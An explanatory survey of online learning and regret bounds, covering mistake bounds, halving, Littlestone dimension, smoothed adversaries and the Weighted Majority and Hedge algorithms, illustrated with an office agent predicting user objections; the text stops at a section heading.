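# Online Learning, Online Convex Optimisation and Regret Bounds

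## The prediction game and what regret measures

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that deals with a learner that repeatedly makes predictions or decisions, finds out after each one how good it was, and incurs losses for its errors along the way. "Online" means that data arrive one item at a time and the learner must respond to each item before the next one comes. The usual examples are spam filtering, ad placement, network routing and investment. Online convex optimisation is the version of the theory for decisions that vary continuously, such as how to divide money among several shares. In both, researchers judge a learner by its *regret*, which is its total loss minus the total loss of some fixed rule on the same data. A *regret bound* is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this difference.

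The ceiling holds for every sequence of data the setting allows. Most statistical theory assumes that past and future examples come from one fixed source. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) surveys methods that don't need this assumption. The data may be random, follow a fixed pattern, or come from someone who watches the learner and tries to make it fail.

### The protocol

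The game runs for T rounds, and T is called the horizon. Each round t has four steps:

1. The learner receives an input xₜ.
2. It commits to a prediction pₜ.
3. The correct answer yₜ comes out, and the learner suffers a loss ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) between 0 and 1.
4. The learner updates whatever it predicts with, and the next round begins.

For example, suppose an office agent is a program that sends mail, files documents and books meetings for a user. Before each of 10,000 tasks, it predicts whether the user would object to the action it has planned. The input is the task and the planned action, and the prediction is "objects" or "accepts". A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, so T is 10,000 and the agent's total loss is its number of wrong predictions. The agent can also draw on a list of 1,000 candidate rules, such as "the user objects to anything that leaves the company".

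The more familiar way to build such a predictor is to train it on a sample of past cases, then freeze it and test it on new ones. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes this as a training phase, where all the learning happens, followed by a working phase, where mistakes begin to count. An online learner has no separate training set. Its mistakes count from the first task, and it keeps learning as long as tasks arrive. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, points out that nobody can tune an online algorithm on validation data, because there is only one stream and the learner passes through it once, and that "overfitting" has no meaning in this setting. If the data are independent draws from one source, a learner with low regret can still be converted into a fixed predictor with an ordinary statistical guarantee.

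### Why the measure is relative

Without further assumptions, no theorem is available that limits how many mistakes the agent makes. If the user's reactions were coin tosses, any predictor would be wrong on about 5,000 of the 10,000 tasks, and Hazan (2021), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, notes that random guessing already does that well. An adversary that chooses the data can make the learner wrong every time by posing the same question each round, waiting for the answer and declaring the opposite to be correct. The learner's mistakes are then no evidence about the quality of its method.

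We can still ask how much worse the learner did than it had to. Orabona introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, you guess it, and your loss is the squared difference. If the numbers were independent draws from a distribution with variance σ², a player who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time. This gives the lowest possible expected total loss, σ²T over T rounds, so a fair score for any other player is the excess over σ²T. When the numbers are arbitrary, the benchmark is instead the total loss of the best single guess in hindsight, and the learner's excess over it is the regret.

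For a prediction rule h, the regret after T rounds is

Regret(h) = Σₜ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − Σₜ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

where both sums run from round 1 to round T. The rule h is the *comparator*. Given a whole set H of rules, the *comparator class*, the regret against the class is the largest of these values, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best rule in H. The learner does not need to know which rule that is. Usually nobody does until the last round is over.

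Anyone judging a regret figure has to ask for a second number, the comparator's own loss. If the best of the 1,000 rules is wrong on 3,000 tasks, an agent with a regret of 200 is wrong on 3,200. That is excellent regret and probably a useless agent. A richer class may contain a better rule, but a larger class is also harder to compete with. (There are stronger kinds of regret, in which the comparator may itself change over time.)

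### Five rounds by hand

Suppose the class contains two rules. Under rule A, the user objects to anything that goes outside the company. Under rule B, the user objects to anything that deletes or overwrites something. The learner copies whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far, and copies A when they are tied.

| Round | Planned action | Rule A | Rule B | Learner | User | Loss of A / B / learner |
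|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a draft contract to a client | objects | accepts | objects | objects | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | Delete duplicate invoices | accepts | objects | accepts | objects | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| 3 | Send a supplier a meeting invitation | objects | accepts | objects | accepts | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| 4 | Overwrite an old price list | accepts | objects | objects | objects | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 5 | Delete a cancelled calendar entry | accepts | objects | objects | accepts | 0 / 1 / 1 |
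| Total | | | | | | 3 / 2 / 3 |

The learner's regret is 3 − 3 = 0 against rule A and 3 − 2 = 1 against rule B, so its regret against the class is 1, or 0.2 per round. Regret can also be negative. A learner that happened to copy A in rounds 1 and 5 and B in rounds 2 to 4 would have made no mistakes, and its regret would have been −2.

### What sublinear regret means for the average round

Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than T. Regret divided by T then shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner's average loss per round is no worse than the comparator's. If an algorithm's regret never exceeds √T, it makes at most 100 extra mistakes over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and at most 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Some problems allow much lower regret. Orabona proves that in the guessing game, a player who always guesses the average of the numbers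 seen so far has regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 41 after 10,000 rounds.

A learner with sublinear regret is called *no-regret*, which is misleading. In the √T example, the total number of extra mistakes grows without limit as the horizon grows, though the average per round falls. Sublinearity alone also guarantees little at any particular horizon. For example, a bound of 50√T is sublinear, but at 10,000 rounds it equals 5,000, half the number of rounds.

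### Realizable and agnostic settings

Without one more restriction, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. The argument goes back to Thomas Cover, and Shalev-Shwartz gives it in a few lines. Suppose the class contains one rule that always predicts "objects" and another that always predicts "accepts". The opponent waits for the learner's prediction and then declares the opposite, so the learner makes T mistakes. Exactly one of the two rules is right in every round, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes. The regret is therefore at least T/2, which is 5,000 for the office agent.

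There are two standard ways around this. One is to assume that some rule in the class is right in every round, which makes the setting *realizable*. The comparator's loss is then zero, so regret equals the number of mistakes the learner makes. A *mistake bound* is a limit on that number that holds for every sequence of inputs. For the office agent, realizability means that one of the 1,000 rules matches the user's reaction on all 10,000 tasks, even when the user is in a bad mood. I would not expect that of a real user, but it is the simplest case, so the arithmetic starts there. A mistake bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone observes that an opponent can repeat one familiar case for as long as it likes before introducing cases the learner has not mastered, so the few mistakes the bound allows may all fall in the agent's last week.

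The other way is to assume nothing about the rules, which makes the setting *agnostic*, and to let the learner randomise its predictions. The learner chooses a probability of predicting "objects", and the opponent must fix the correct answer before the prediction is drawn. The opponent may know the learner's method and all its earlier draws. This small restriction on the opponent is enough to make Cover's argument fail, and the theory then bounds the expected regret, averaged over the learner's random draws.

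### What the adversary may see, and what the learner may see

An *adversary* is whatever produces the inputs and losses. It need not be hostile or a person. An adversary is *oblivious* if the inputs and losses it produces don't depend on the learner's earlier decisions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the whole table of costs is complete before round 1. An *adaptive* adversary reacts to earlier decisions, so it is the natural model when the learner's actions change its surroundings. Examples include spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter and a well-meaning user who grows wary after the agent sends one embarrassing email.

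This distinction affects what a regret bound is worth. Against an oblivious adversary, regret is what the learner would have saved by following the comparator from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that against an adaptive one this reading fails, because the formula charges the comparator with reactions that the learner's own conduct provoked. In their example a learner finds an action to which the adversary always responds by making every option cost 1 in the next round. By repeating that action the learner keeps its regret constant, since all its competitors now do as badly as it does, and it has learned nothing about acting well. The wary user is a mild case of the same thing. (Their alternative, policy regret, uses the loss the comparator would really have met.)

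Problems also differ in what the learner sees after each round. With *full information* it sees the loss of every option it could have chosen, and with *bandit feedback* it sees only the loss of the one it chose. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi illustrates the difference with a learner that sorts items under ten labels. Under full information it learns the correct label, while under bandit feedback it learns only whether its own label was right. With two labels there is no difference, because learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. Cesa-Bianchi also describes selective feedback, as when a spam filter gets feedback from the user only on mail that reached the inbox. The office agent would more likely face this problem, since it may never find out whether it was right when it predicts an objection and drops the action. For now, we assume that the user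 comments on every planned action, including the ones the agent would have dropped.

### Convexity

So far the learner has picked from a list. Often the learner must instead choose a value on a continuous scale, which has infinitely many options. Hazan explains that an infinite set of options needs some structure, because otherwise an adversary can keep assigning a high loss to whatever the learner picks while giving some untried option zero loss. Losses must also be bounded, or the first could be so large that the learner can never make up for it.

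The structure that most of the theory relies on is convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A loss function f is convex if mixing two decisions never costs more than the same mix of their costs. In symbols, for any decisions w and v and any α between 0 and 1,

f(αw + (1 − α)v) ≤ αf(w) + (1 − α)f(v).

Suppose the office agent reports a probability p that the user will object, and its loss is (1 − p)² when the user does object. This loss is convex. It falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, and its curve lies below the straight line between those endpoints. Reports of 0.2 and 0.8 have losses of 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, while the halfway report of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. Now suppose instead that the loss is 1 for any report below 0.5 and 0 for any other report. This step function is not convex, because reports of 0.2 and 0.6 have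 an average loss of 0.5, but the report halfway between them, 0.4, has a loss of 1. The function is also flat except at 0.5, so the learner usually can't tell from a small change in the report which way to move.

Randomising the prediction also makes the loss convex. A learner that predicts "objects" with probability p has an expected loss of |p − y|, where y is 1 if the user objects and 0 if not. For either value of y, this loss is a straight line in p and therefore convex. Shalev-Shwartz treats randomisation as one way to turn a yes-or-no problem into a convex one.

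### Origins

Regret comes from statistics and game theory. By Orabona's account, Leonard Savage proposed the quantity in 1951 for single decisions, and John Milnor seems to have suggested the name. James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in a 1957 paper, with a strategy whose average regret tends to zero. Few people recognised the paper's significance, which computer scientists rediscovered in the 1990s, according to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010). Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied repeated games whose payoffs are lists of numbers and showed when a player can steer the average payoff into a target set. He pointed out the same year that essentially Hannan's guarantee follows as a special case. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*,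 later proved that the implication also holds in the other direction. Littlestone's 1988 paper brought worst-case mistake counting to the learning of yes-or-no rules, along with an algorithm that works well when most of the input is irrelevant. Zinkevich (2003) introduced the convex version of the game in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*. His motivating example was a factory or farm that has to decide what to produce before the value of the goods is known.

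## Counting mistakes when one rule is always right

Suppose that one of the office agent's 1,000 rules matches the user's reaction on every task, but the agent doesn't know which one. It could follow any rule that has been right so far and switch to another when that rule fails. Shalev-Shwartz calls this learner Consistent. Each mistake eliminates at least one rule, so the agent makes at most 999 mistakes, and in a bad case it does make that many. Let each rule name a different client and predict that the user objects to mail for that client and to nothing else. While the agent follows the rule about client 1, the adversary has it write to client 1, and the user accepts. The agent switches to the rule about client 2, and the adversary repeats the process until only one rule is left.

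### Halving

The *halving algorithm* keeps the same list of surviving rules (the version space) but predicts whatever most of them predict. After the user reacts, the agent deletes every rule that was wrong.

The proof of its mistake bound is short. When the agent is wrong, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the surviving rules go. Starting from N rules, at most N/2ᴹ remain after M mistakes. The perfect rule always survives, so N/2ᴹ is at least 1, and therefore

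M ≤ log₂ N.

For N = 1,000 the logarithm is 9.97, so the agent makes at most 9 mistakes. In the worst case the list shrinks from 1,000 rules to 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. The number of tasks does not appear in the bound, so the limit is 9 for 10,000 tasks and also for ten million. Long lists are cheap too, since a million rules allow only 19 mistakes. (An agent that could abstain whenever the surviving rules disagreed would make no mistakes at all, but it might abstain 999 times.)

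### The mistake tree

The rules determine whether any learner can make fewer than 9 mistakes. With the client rules above, an agent that predicts "accepts" until the user first objects makes only one mistake, because that objection identifies the client. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Littlestone instead measures difficulty with a tree of questions.

In an example with four rules, the user objects to any payment above €100, €200, €300 or €400, depending on which rule is right. The adversary first asks about a payment of €250.

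- If the answer is "objects", the limit is €100 or €200, and the next question is about €150.
- If the answer is "accepts", the limit is €300 or €400, and the next question is about €350.

Each of the four possible sequences of answers fits one of the rules. A class *shatters* a tree when every path through the tree fits some rule in the class. The adversary can then start at the top, declare the opposite of each prediction correct, and follow the matching branch. This makes the learner wrong at every step while some rule remains consistent with every answer.

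The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of the deepest tree it shatters. Here it is 2, because a tree of depth 3 has eight paths and each path needs its own rule. By the same argument, a class of N rules has a dimension of at most log₂ N. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the dimension, and randomising the predictions can at best halve this minimum.

Suppose the office agent's 1,000 rules are 1,000 different payment limits. Daga and Ramu (2026) show in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that a chain of c such rules has dimension log₂ c, rounded down. An adversary can therefore force 9 mistakes, and halving, which here amounts to binary search, is optimal.

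### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* achieves the lower limit for every class. Like halving, it splits the surviving rules for each new input into those that predict "objects" and those that predict "accepts", but it gives the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension rather than the group with more rules.

The algorithm makes at most d mistakes on a class of dimension d. If both groups had dimension d, each would shatter a tree of depth d. Putting the current input on top, with one of these trees under each answer, would produce a shattered tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible. So at most one group has dimension d, and if one does, the algorithm gives that group's answer. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least 1. After d mistakes the dimension is 0, so the remaining rules agree on every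 input and the learner can't be wrong again.

Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm can make different predictions. Suppose 996 of the 1,000 rules predict that the user objects to press releases and to mail for one client, a different client in each rule, and to nothing else. The other four predict no objection to press releases or client mail, but cover every combination of objecting or not objecting to deletions and to calendar changes. The adversary starts with a press release. Halving follows the 996 and predicts an objection, but the user accepts. The adversary can then force two more mistakes, one on a deletion and one on a calendar change, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts that the user will accept the press release, because the four rules have dimension 2 and the 996 only have dimension 1. It never makes more than two mistakes on this list of rules.

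Researchers know the exact dimension of only a handful of natural classes. Daga and Ramu added the class of intervals, which contains rules such as "the user objects to any payment within a certain band". With 1,000 possible amounts, there are 500,501 such rules, and their formula gives a dimension of 18. The natural method is to wait for the first objection and then run a binary search for each end of the band. For about half of the domain sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force this method to make one more mistake than the optimum, but never two more. Mistake bounds compare learners only by their worst cases, and on random data Daga and Ramu's optimal learner makes more mistakes on average than the natural method.

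### Thresholds and random data

A rule of the form "the user objects to any amount above a" is a *threshold*. Let a be any number between 0 and 1. The adversary asks about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range of limits that are still possible. There is always another number in between, so the tree never ends. The class has infinite Littlestone dimension, and an adversary can make the agent wrong on all 10,000 tasks. (Real amounts have limited precision. If payments come in whole cents up to €1,000, there are about 100,000 thresholds and the dimension is 16.)

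The same class is easy to learn when the data are random. Suppose the amounts are independent draws from one distribution, and the agent predicts an objection to anything above the largest amount the user has accepted so far. It is wrong only when a new amount is acceptable and larger than every earlier acceptable one. In round t, the probability that the newest of the t draws is the largest acceptable one is at most 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8.

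Statistical learning theory measures difficulty on random data by the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold produces an objection to the smaller of two amounts but not to the larger. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension and can be far lower, as it is for thresholds.

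### Smoothed adversaries

The attack on thresholds works only if the adversary can place each input exactly inside a gap that keeps shrinking. A *smoothed adversary* instead picks a probability distribution in each round, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far, but it may not give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times that set's probability under a fixed base distribution. This limit prevents the adversary from placing inputs precisely. At σ = 1 the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains its full power.

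Suppose the base distribution is uniform and σ is 0.01. After ten halvings, the gap is 1/1,024 of the range, and the adversary can place a point in it with a probability of at most about 10%. After twenty halvings, that probability is at most about 0.01%.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that a finite VC dimension is then enough for sublinear regret, even if no rule is perfect. For VC dimension d, the main term of their bound is √(Td ln(T/(dσ))), up to constants and further logarithms. For thresholds at σ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this is about 370. Their proof constructs a pool of independent uniform draws that, with high probability, contains every input the adversary produces. The pool has about 1/σ times as many draws as there are inputs, or roughly a million here. If few of the draws fall into a small region fixed in advance,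 then few of the adversary's inputs do either.

Alexander Rakhlin and colleagues proposed smoothed adversaries for online learning in 2011. According to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (Block and Simchowitz, 2022), their proof showed that a good learner exists without constructing one, and it did not reach logarithmic regret in the realizable case. Most of the efficient algorithms that followed need samples from the base distribution, and it is hard to see where an office agent would get them. In the realizable case, however, the Consistent learner, which picks a rule that fits all past data, has sublinear regret against a smoothed adversary without knowing the base distribution.

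*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, October 2026) also removed the need for a perfect rule. In each round, its learner adds random noise to the record of past data and picks the rule that does best on the noisy record. The learner doesn't need to know the base distribution, σ or T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about d√(T/σ), which is 1,000 in the threshold example. The dependence on T and σ is the best possible for a learner with so little information.

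AI models played a large part in this proof. Over July and August, the researchers worked with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol on a different algorithm and obtained a regret bound that grew with T^(3/4). In the threshold example, that bound equals the number of tasks, 10,000, so it would have been useless. On September 6, GPT 6 Astra proposed the change to the algorithm that led to the final version. The researchers completed the proof in further exchanges with the model and checked every claim themselves.

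### Learners that must use a rule from the class

Halving and the Standard Optimal Algorithm predict by comparing groups of rules, so their sequence of predictions may not match any single rule in the class. Such learners are called *improper*. A *proper* learner must commit to a rule from the class before it sees the next input. An office might require this so that somebody can look up the rule the agent is following.

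This requirement can greatly increase the number of mistakes a deterministic learner makes. The Consistent learner is proper, and it makes 999 mistakes on the client rules, even though their dimension is 1. With infinitely many clients, it could be wrong in every round.

A proper learner can protect itself by drawing its rule at random. Suppose the agent draws evenly from the surviving rules, and a fraction q of them is wrong about the next task. Its probability of a mistake is q, and the list shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. Since q is at most −ln(1 − q), these probabilities add up to at most ln N, or 6.9 expected mistakes for 1,000 rules. (This can be lower than 9 because the adversary has to fix the answer before the draw.)

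That argument gives no bound for an infinite class. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, settled how much properness increases the number of mistakes in general. For a class of Littlestone dimension L, a randomised proper learner can keep its expected mistakes to the order of L log T. The best earlier bound was of order L log⁶ T. At 10,000 rounds the natural logarithm is 9.2 and its sixth power is about 610,000, so, constants aside, the earlier bound exceeded the number of rounds and gave no guarantee.

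Their learner imitates the Standard Optimal Algorithm. If some random mixture of the surviving rules disagrees with that algorithm with probability at most 2/T on every input, the learner draws its rule from the mixture. Otherwise, the surviving rules can be covered by T³ smaller groups, each of lower dimension. The learner then runs a separate copy of itself on each group and gives more weight to copies that have made fewer mistakes. Since the dimension can fall at most L times, T³ᴸ copies are enough, and not knowing the right copy in advance adds a number of mistakes proportional to the logarithm of that number, 3L log T. The factor log T is unavoidable for some classes, including the client rules with about T/log T clients. Other classes can be learned properly with only L mistakes.

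### Predicting and generating text

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a learner that has to predict the last of M tokens generated this way by an unknown rule from a class of dimension L. If the learner sees the whole chain after each round, it can guarantee at most L mistakes, however long the chain is. As with the Standard Optimal Algorithm, at most one possible chain leaves the dimension of the surviving rules unchanged, so the learner predicts that one. If it sees only the last token, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to L log M.

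The intermediate tokens can matter even more for running time. When the generating rules are linear thresholds, which add up weighted bits and compare the sum with a limit, the optimal number of mistakes is of the same order whether or not the learner sees the chain. But there is a fast learner that keeps its mistakes reasonably low when it sees the chain, and under a standard hardness assumption, no fast learner can do so without it. All of these results assume deterministic rules. If the rules choose tokens at random, a learner that sees only the last token can have regret that grows exponentially with M, even with just two candidate rules. This exception matters because deployed language models usually sample their tokens at random.

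Generating text is a different problem, since the learner may never find out that its output was wrong. In Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, a generator must produce new strings from an unknown language, one of N candidates. After each attempt it sees one valid string, but is not told whether its own was valid. It can still limit its mistakes to log₂ N, which rounds down to 9 for 1,000 candidates.

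The algorithm gives each of the N languages a weight of 1 and outputs the unused string for which the languages containing it have the largest total weight. When a valid string arrives, the algorithm sets the weight of every language that lacks it to zero and doubles the weight of every language that contains it but lacks the generator's string. The total weight never rises, because the languages containing the generator's string had at least as much total weight as those containing the valid one. The true language's weight doubles with every mistake but can't exceed the total, which starts at N, so the generator makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

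For an infinite list of languages, a generator can keep its number of mistakes proportional to the logarithm of the true language's position on the list. On some lists, however, it cannot also stop making mistakes as early as the best known methods do, because any generator that stops that early must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to the position itself.

### Running time, and whether anyone can compute the dimension

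Halving checks every surviving rule in every round. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 tasks that is at most ten million checks, which a computer can do easily. But suppose a task has 100 yes-or-no features, and each rule requires a feature to be present, requires it to be absent or ignores it. Halving would make at most 158 mistakes on the 3¹⁰⁰ possible rules, but no computer could store the list. A shortcut exists for this class. The learner starts with all 200 possible conditions and deletes those violated by any task that draws a real objection, which leads to at most 101 mistakes. No shortcut works for every class. Voitovych and colleagues note that online learning can remain intractable even for a learner that has a fast way of finding the rule that best fits any past data.

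The Standard Optimal Algorithm is even harder to run, because each round requires computing the Littlestone dimension of two groups of rules. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2017 that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, even when given a complete table of rules and inputs.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this result to language models. They treat a model's safe responses as a class of rules and assume that the model can produce the right one. The number of mistakes it makes on a restricted request is then at least the dimension of the class. Since nobody can approximate that dimension efficiently, they argue, nobody can predict how many mistakes the model will make. They see this as an advantage because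 attackers cannot predict the number either.

The argument proves less than it seems to. The hardness result is about the worst classes, whereas a simple formula gives the dimension for thresholds and intervals. Spelda and Stritecky can construct a set of safe responses that is hard in this sense, but they don't show that any real model's safe responses are. The bound log₂ N is also easy to compute for any finite list, although it can be far too high, as with the client rules. More importantly, the dimension is the number of mistakes an optimal learner would need, and there is no reason to think that a language model is an optimal learner, so knowing the dimension exactly would not limit the model's errors.

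Their demonstration is also weak. It consists of a few prompts about a single question. They treat a safe response of 13 tokens as evidence of a mistake tree of depth 13, but a shattered tree of that depth needs 8,192 different responses. Attackers need only one prompt that works, and they can't tell from the dimension whether they have found it.

### If no rule is perfect

Halving's assumption that one rule is perfect is a more serious weakness than its running time. If the user objects once out of bad temper, halving deletes the best rule and never restores it. Later answers may delete all the other rules, and the algorithm then cannot make a prediction.

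The effect of having no perfect rule depends on the feedback. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study questions with several acceptable answers, such as prompts for a language model. In one example there are only three rules, and after each round the learner sees one acceptable answer but not whether its own was acceptable. If one of the rules is perfect, the learner can get by with at most one mistake. If none is, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When the learner sees every acceptable answer, regret on the same three rules stays below a constant.

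The office agent has full feedback, so it can restore all 1,000 rules whenever the list is empty and start again. Emptying the list takes at most 10 mistakes, and the best rule must be wrong at least once each time. If the best rule is wrong k times, the agent makes at most 10k + 9 mistakes. For k = 10 this bound is 109, which is tolerable, but for k = 3,000 it is 30,009, three times the number of tasks. Randomised learners do much better by lowering a rule's weight after an error instead of deleting the rule. Their regret is roughly √(LT) on any class of finite Littlestone dimension L.

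## Combining rules when none is always right

Halving deletes a rule after one mistake. The *Weighted Majority* algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, only reduces the rule's influence. All 1,000 rules start with a weight of 1. The agent gives the answer whose supporting rules have the greater total weight, and after the user reacts, it halves the weight of every rule that was wrong.

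When the agent is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on wrong rules, so halving their weights reduces the total to at most three quarters of what it was. After M mistakes, the total is at most 1,000 × (3/4)ᴹ. If the best rule has been wrong k times, its weight is (1/2)ᵏ, so the total is at least that much. Solving for M gives at most 2.41k + 24 mistakes. For k = 3,000, the limit is 7,252, which is far below the 30,009 for restarted halving but still more than twice the best rule's 3,000 mistakes.

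### Why the learner has to randomise

A milder penalty brings the factor of 2.41 closer to 2, but no deterministic learner can guarantee a factor below 2. An adversary can show this with Cover's two constant rules, one always predicting "objects" and the other "accepts". For the first 6,000 tasks, the adversary declares the opposite of whatever the agent predicts. One rule is wrong on at most 3,000 of these tasks, and the adversary makes that rule right on the remaining 4,000. The agent has then made at least 6,000 mistakes and the best rule at most 3,000.

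The trouble comes from rounds in which the weight is almost evenly split. A deterministic agent must pick one side, and the adversary can make that side wrong, so the agent makes a mistake while only about half of the weight shrinks. An agent that tosses a coin in such a round is wrong with probability ½ whatever the answer is, provided the answer doesn't depend on the toss. If the office agent shows the user its prediction before asking for a reaction, and the prediction influences the reaction, the guarantees for randomised learners no longer apply.

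### Hedge

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's *Hedge* algorithm (1997) is the standard randomised version. (The names are not used consistently: Shalev-Shwartz calls the randomised algorithm Weighted Majority too.) Every rule again starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The agent picks a rule at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
2. It makes the prediction of that rule.
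3. After the user reacts, it multiplies the weight of every wrong rule by e^(−η).

A rule with k mistakes has a weight of e^(−ηk), where η is the *learning rate*, so a higher rate penalises each mistake more. If losses can take any value between 0 and 1, the agent multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss). Hedge is a special case of mirror descent, a method for choosing from a continuous set of decisions.

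On the five tasks worked through earlier, with rules A (objects to anything leaving the company) and B (objects to anything that deletes or overwrites), a learning rate of 1.05 gives these results:

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Wrong rule | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | B | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.35 | A | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | A | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.35 | A | 0.26 |
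| 5 | 0.04 | 0.35 | B | 0.89 |
| Total | | | | 2.89 |

Rule B makes two mistakes, so Hedge's expected regret is 0.89.

### The proof

The proof follows the total weight, as for Weighted Majority. Let W be the total before some round, and let q be the share of it that belongs to the rules about to be wrong. Then q is also the agent's probability of a mistake. After the update, the total is

W(1 − q + qe^(−η)).

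Consider the logarithm of the factor in brackets as a function of η. It is 0 at η = 0, its slope there is −q, and its second derivative is never more than 1/4. Therefore

ln(1 − q + qe^(−η)) ≤ −ηq + η²/8.

Now add this up over all T rounds. The logarithm of the total weight starts at ln N and ends no higher than ln N − ηQ + η²T/8, where Q is the sum of the probabilities q, or the expected number of mistakes. It also ends no lower than −ηk, because the best rule alone has a weight of e^(−ηk). Putting the two together and solving for Q gives

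Q ≤ k + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof makes no assumption about where the user's reactions come from. The result bounds the expected number of mistakes, and a high-probability bound takes an extra step.

### Choosing the learning rate

The last two terms are the regret. The first of them is large when η is small, because the agent then takes a long time to move its weight away from bad rules. The second is large when η is large, because the agent overreacts to single mistakes. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

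η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln N / 2).

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz state the theorem in this form in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009). For 1,000 rules and 10,000 tasks, the rate is about 0.074, so a rule loses about 7% of its weight with each mistake. The two terms are 93 each, so the agent is expected to make at most 186 more mistakes than the best rule, or 1.9% of tasks. (A simpler proof in Shalev-Shwartz's survey gives 2√(T ln N), which would be 526.) The first bound grows very slowly with the number of rules, and would rise only to 263 for a million rules.

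The rate doesn't have to be exact. If it is off by a factor of two in either direction, the bound rises from 186 to 232, and if it is off by a factor of ten, the bound rises to 938.

An agent that doesn't know how many tasks will come can still use Hedge. The simplest method is the *doubling trick*, in which the agent tunes Hedge for one task, then restarts it tuned for two tasks, then four, and so on. The bounds for these blocks add up to at most 3.4 times the bound for a known horizon, or about 630 at 10,000 tasks. This method is wasteful because every restart throws away the weights. A better method is to lower the rate gradually. If the agent uses η = 2√(ln N / t) in round t and applies it to each rule's whole record, a small extension of the proof shows that the regret is at most √(T ln N), or 263 at 10,000 tasks.

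### When the best rule is rarely wrong

The term ηT/8 charges the agent for every round, including those in which nearly all the weight is on rules that are right. If the best rule makes few mistakes, that is too pessimistic. Bounding the shrinking factor by e^(−q(1 − e^(−η))) instead gives

Q ≤ (ηk + ln N)/(1 − e^(−η)),

which doesn't contain T at all. With the right learning rate, this is at most k + √(2k ln N) + ln N. For k = 100 the rate is 0.32, more than four times as high as before, and a wrong rule loses 27% of its weight. When one rule is perfect, the agent can make the rate as high as it likes. Hedge then turns into the learner that draws at random from the surviving rules, with 6.9 expected mistakes.

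The table compares the limits on total mistakes for 1,000 rules and 10,000 tasks. The limits for Hedge are on expected mistakes.

| Mistakes of the best rule | Restarted halving | Weighted Majority | Hedge tuned to 10,000 tasks | Hedge tuned to the best rule's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 24 | 186 | 7 |
| 10 | 109 | 48 | 196 | 29 |
| 100 | 1,009 | 265 | 286 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 10,009 | 2,433 | 1,186 | 1,124 |
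| 3,000 | 30,009 | 7,252 | 3,186 | 3,210 |

Tuning to the best rule's mistake count gives the better bound when that rule makes fewer than about 2,300 mistakes. The agent won't normally know this number, but it can start with a low guess and restart with double the guess whenever every rule has exceeded it. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) show that this increases the regret bound by only a small constant factor. For a known k, they also prove a somewhat better bound for a related algorithm, whose regret is at most √(k ln N) + ½ log₂ N. For k = 100, this bound is 31 extra mistakes, compared with 44 for Hedge.

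### Why 186 and not 9

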